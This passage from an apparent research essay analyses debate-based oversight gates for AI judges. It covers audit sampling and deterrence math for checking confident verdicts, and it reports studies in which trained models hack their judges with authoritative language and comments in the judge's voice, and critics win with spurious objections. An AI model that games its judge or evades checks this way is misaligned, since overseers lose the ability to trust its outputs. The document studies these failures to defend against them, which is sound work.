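Suppose a gate lets 700 direct answers stand and 95% of them are right. The other 35 are wrong, and nobody can tell which ones without checking. A 5% error rate is realistic, since JEV was wrong on 5.7% of its most confident verdicts on JudgeBench.

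A developer could audit a random 70 of the 700 cases. The audit would find 3.5 of the 35 errors on average, but the count varies widely in a sample this small. About 95% of such audits would find between one and seven errors, and about 2% would find none.

If the audit finds three errors, the developer can be 95% confident only that the 700 cases contain between 7 and 81 errors, a rate of 1% to 12%. To estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points, the audit would have to cover about 280 of the 700 cases. The developer can avoid that extra work by waiting and pooling the 10% audits from several batches. After ten batches of this size, the audits would have covered 700 of 7,000 cases, and the margin would be about 1.5 points, provided the error rate had stayed the same.

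A small audit detects large changes more reliably than small ones. If the error rate rose to 20%, the audit of 70 would include 14 errors on average instead of 3.5, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to mask.

Even a perfect audit would leave most of the 35 errors in place, because about nine in ten are among the 630 cases it skips. The audit is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, which requires choosing cases at random. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking cases will probably find more errors per check, but won't learn how common errors are.

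The auditor also has to be more reliable than the judge, so debate by itself is a poor auditor. In the earlier example, debate repaired 3% of verdicts on easy questions and spoiled 8%. At those rates, debating 70 confident cases would reverse about eight verdicts, and nearly three quarters of the reversals would be mistakes. Someone who can establish the right answer, perhaps by running the code or asking an expert, would have to check each reversal before counting it as the judge's error.

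For training, it also matters which way the judge errs. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, found that 60% to 65% of its three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. At that rate, 21 to 23 of the 35 errors would reward a wrong answer. A developer with a limited budget might therefore audit confident acceptances more heavily than confident rejections.

### Committing to an answer first

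A gate needs a first verdict, so every judge who hears a debate has already chosen an answer. Having done so could make the judge less easily swayed by the AI's arguments, but it could also lead the judge to read those arguments as support for the first answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the protective effect with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think for themselves. They answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

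When the AI was wrong, 64% of participants chose the same wrong ingredient if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 48% of those using a forcing design. Only 8% chose the right ingredient with immediate suggestions, compared with 27% with forcing. People with no AI help got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

This only moderately supports answering first. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from a pause for thought rather than from committing to an answer. Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions, most of which the AI got right. The AI had no opponent, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate.

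*Confirmation bias*, published in July 2025, gives more reason for worry. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They stated a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. By design, the model's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, still below the model's 75%.

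Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, stating a probability at the start, again after reading GPT-4's answer, and once more after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list didn't help. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

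Doing research made the participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group whose members earned $15 for each right answer. The paper suggests that participants took support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

However, this bias favored the AI's answer rather than the participant's own first guess. In the first study, the average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, so their first guesses can't have held them back much. Every participant in the main comparisons gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, so neither study can show the effect of committing first. The second study is a clearer warning about gates in which the judge reads an AI's answer before giving a first verdict. A judge who leans toward a wrong answer may find reasons in the debate to become more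 confident in it.

One comparison in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is weak evidence that committing to an answer before a debate does little harm. People who answered the same question before and after a debate finished at 57.6%. Those who heard a debate on one question and then answered a related one, on which they had not yet taken a position, finished at 58.4%. But the true difference could be around 15 points in either direction, and the second group's debate hadn't directly addressed their final question.

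A developer can also avoid the problem by giving the debate to a judge who hasn't answered yet. This is easy with an AI judge, because a new session has no record of the first verdict, but human judging requires a second person for every case the gate sends to debate.

### When verdicts become rewards

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, training already reinforces any wrong answer that the judge accepts. A gate gives a further advantage to wrong answers that convince the judge. They always keep their reward because they skip the debate, where wrong answers that leave the judge unsure sometimes lose theirs. This effect doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of the gate or any intent to deceive.

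*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) shows how quickly a judge's confidence can stop indicating whether a solution is right under this kind of training. Wang trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right, calculated from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The judge never saw the right answer and did not change during training.

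Before training, Wang set a threshold for each of 12 pairings of model and judge so that 80% of right answers would pass. Between 16% and 56% of wrong answers also passed, rising to between 47% and 99% after 100 to 150 training steps. On fresh mathematics problems, no pairing gained more than four percentage points on average, and in one pairing accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger model for right answers instead, it gained 5.4 points, so that model did have room to improve.

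Better judges were fooled less, but testing the judge before training would have made it look more reliable than it proved to be. In the pairing with the best starting AUROC, 0.885, the share of wrong answers above the threshold still rose from 16% to 47% during training. In one training example, the solution was right until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge gave it a confidence of 0.82, enough to pass a gate set at 80%.

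Wang's models were tiny and had no critic, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to larger systems. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable model with and without a critic. Without one, the model learned to use authoritative language and to write comments in the judge's voice. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model didn't show these habits late in training. Debate also closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on an answer key.

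In that experiment, though, the critic saw every solution. A gate would call the critic only when the judge was unsure, and solutions written to impress the judge are the most likely to go unreviewed. A critic that trains only on cases where the judge is unsure may also never learn to expose confident mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver gave no benefit over having none.

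Critics can exploit the judge too. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the solver became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues report that, in a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk.

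### How often to check a confident answer

A developer can discourage confident falsehoods by sometimes running the protocol even when the judge is sure. How often the developer needs to do this depends on what the model stands to gain and lose.

Suppose the model could give a false answer that the judge would accept with confidence. If nobody detects it, the model earns *G* more than it would by answering honestly. If someone does, it earns *L* less. The protocol runs on a share *p* of confident cases and exposes a false answer with probability *d*. The average payoff from a false answer, compared with an honest one, is then

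(1 − *pd*) × *G* − *pd* × *L*.

Honesty pays when this is below zero, which means

*pd* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the right side is 0.1. If the protocol exposes 80% of false answers, *p* must exceed 12.5%. The 10% audit described above would fall short, because the average payoff from a false answer would still be positive, at 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.20.

The check rate for confident cases matters, not the overall rate. Suppose a gate sends the 300 cases where the judge is unsure to debate and lets the 700 confident ones through. The overall check rate is 30%, well above 12.5%, but *p* is zero for a model whose false answers make the judge confident, because none of those answers are debated.

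The most important assumption is that the model can't predict which cases will be checked. If the developer audits only short answers because experts can read them quickly, training may produce a model that is honest in short answers and unreliable in long ones. The developer should therefore choose which cases to audit at random, after the model has answered.

The condition also assumes that a check never condemns an honest answer. If it does so with probability *f*, at the same cost *L*, the requirement becomes

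*p* > *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*) − *fL*).

With *f* = 0.1, the required rate rises only from 12.5% to 14.1%. But an honest answer would then lose about 0.13 on average, so a model that could decline the question might do better by declining.

A penalty nine times the gain is also a strong assumption. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the basic reward was the share of eight sampled judge votes that the solution won, so it ranged from 0 to 1. Suppose that a false answer earns 1 if it goes undetected and 0 if exposed, while an honest attempt earns *h* on average. Then *G* = 1 − *h* and *L* = *h*, and honesty earns more on average only when *pd* exceeds 1 − *h*. If honest attempts at a hard problem earn 0.3 on average, *pd* has to exceed 0.7. With *d* = 0.8, the developer would have to check more than 87.5% of confident cases. Without an added penalty, deterrence is weakest on hard problems,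 where a developer would most want it.

An 80% detection rate is also optimistic. The closest available measurements are the shares of judges' wrong verdicts that debate corrected in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The table uses these shares as rough stand-ins for *d*, keeping *G* = 1 and *L* = 9.

| Chance that debate exposes a false answer | Confident cases to check | Extra debates per 700 |
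|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed above) | 12.5% | 88 |
| 43% (GPT-5.2 as judge) | 23% | 162 |
| 35% (human judges) | 28% | 199 |
| 18% (Claude Sonnet 4 as judge) | 56% | 392 |

These repair rates cover verdicts at every level of confidence, and debate may repair a smaller share of confident mistakes. Even checking every case would not be enough if the detection rate were below 10%.

Clever rhetoric could lower the detection rate further. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: an early framing meant to have a lasting influence, logical fallacies, needless jargon, or extra length. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used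 it, whether or not that side was right. None of the four styles had a significant effect alone.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may sway judges less than these debates did, though a debater trained to win might sway them more. If the share of false answers that debate exposes fell by 8.6 percentage points, the required check rate would rise from 12.5% to 14% if that share had been 80%, but from 28% to about 38% if it had been 35%.

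### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to debate a random sample of the confident cases, which adds few debates when debate works well. In the example with 300 unsure cases and 700 confident ones, debating 12.5% of the confident cases brings the total to 388 debates, compared with 1,000 for debating everything. With Claude Sonnet 4's repair rate, the total rises to 692, which eliminates most of the reduction in debates that the gate provides.

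The extra debates can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If debate loses five right answers per 100 easy cases, as in the earlier worked example, 88 random debates would lose about four and 392 would lose about 20. The developer could avoid this by keeping the direct verdict unless a trusted check confirms that the debate was right to reverse it. The same check would protect honest answers from undeserved penalties.

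Adding a second judge takes only one more verdict per case, instead of a whole debate. The gate would accept a confident answer only if both judges agreed. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three stronger language models on 83 cases that JEV had confidently got wrong. The median of their three answers matched JEV's wrong answer in 82 of them. Agreement this close might mean that some of the reference labels were wrong, but a second opinion of this kind would catch very few of the 35 errors. Asking the same model repeatedly is no safer, because its samples can all agree and still be wrong, as happened in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

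Carro and colleagues' results on juries are similar. In some panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they told most of the judges to hold a false belief. Voting preserved the majority's error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly help. Panels of seven that mixed models and assigned personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the case. Among people, voting weighted by confidence reached 65.3% after debate, compared with 61.3% for individual judges.

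A second signal is more likely to help if it doesn't depend on reading the model's argument. A calculator would have caught the sum that fooled Wang's judge, and a test suite can catch some faulty code however well the model explains it. The judge could also solve the problem before seeing the model's answer, and call a debate if their answers differ. That takes one more attempt per case, and it helps only if the judge can solve the problem.

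The remaining remedy is to demand more confidence when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose an error costs *K* times as much as a debate, and the judge has confidence *c*. Ignoring the verdicts that debate might spoil, a debate is worth running when

(1 − *c*) × *d* × *K* > 1.

With *d* = 0.8, a verdict at 95% confidence is worth debating if an error would cost more than 25 times as much as a debate. At 99% confidence, the error would have to cost more than 125 times as much. A developer might therefore accept a restaurant recommendation without a debate at 80% confidence, but debate a change to a payment system even at 99%.

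This concentrates checks where errors do the most damage, but a model can often distinguish high-stakes cases from low-stakes ones. If low-stakes cases are never checked, training can still reward confident falsehoods there, and the habit may spread to cases that matter more. Some random checks on low-stakes cases would therefore still be necessary. The formula also assumes that the judge's confidence is reliable, which is risky once a model has trained against that judge. The random checks can also help with this by supplying fresh cases with known answers for resetting the threshold as training continues.
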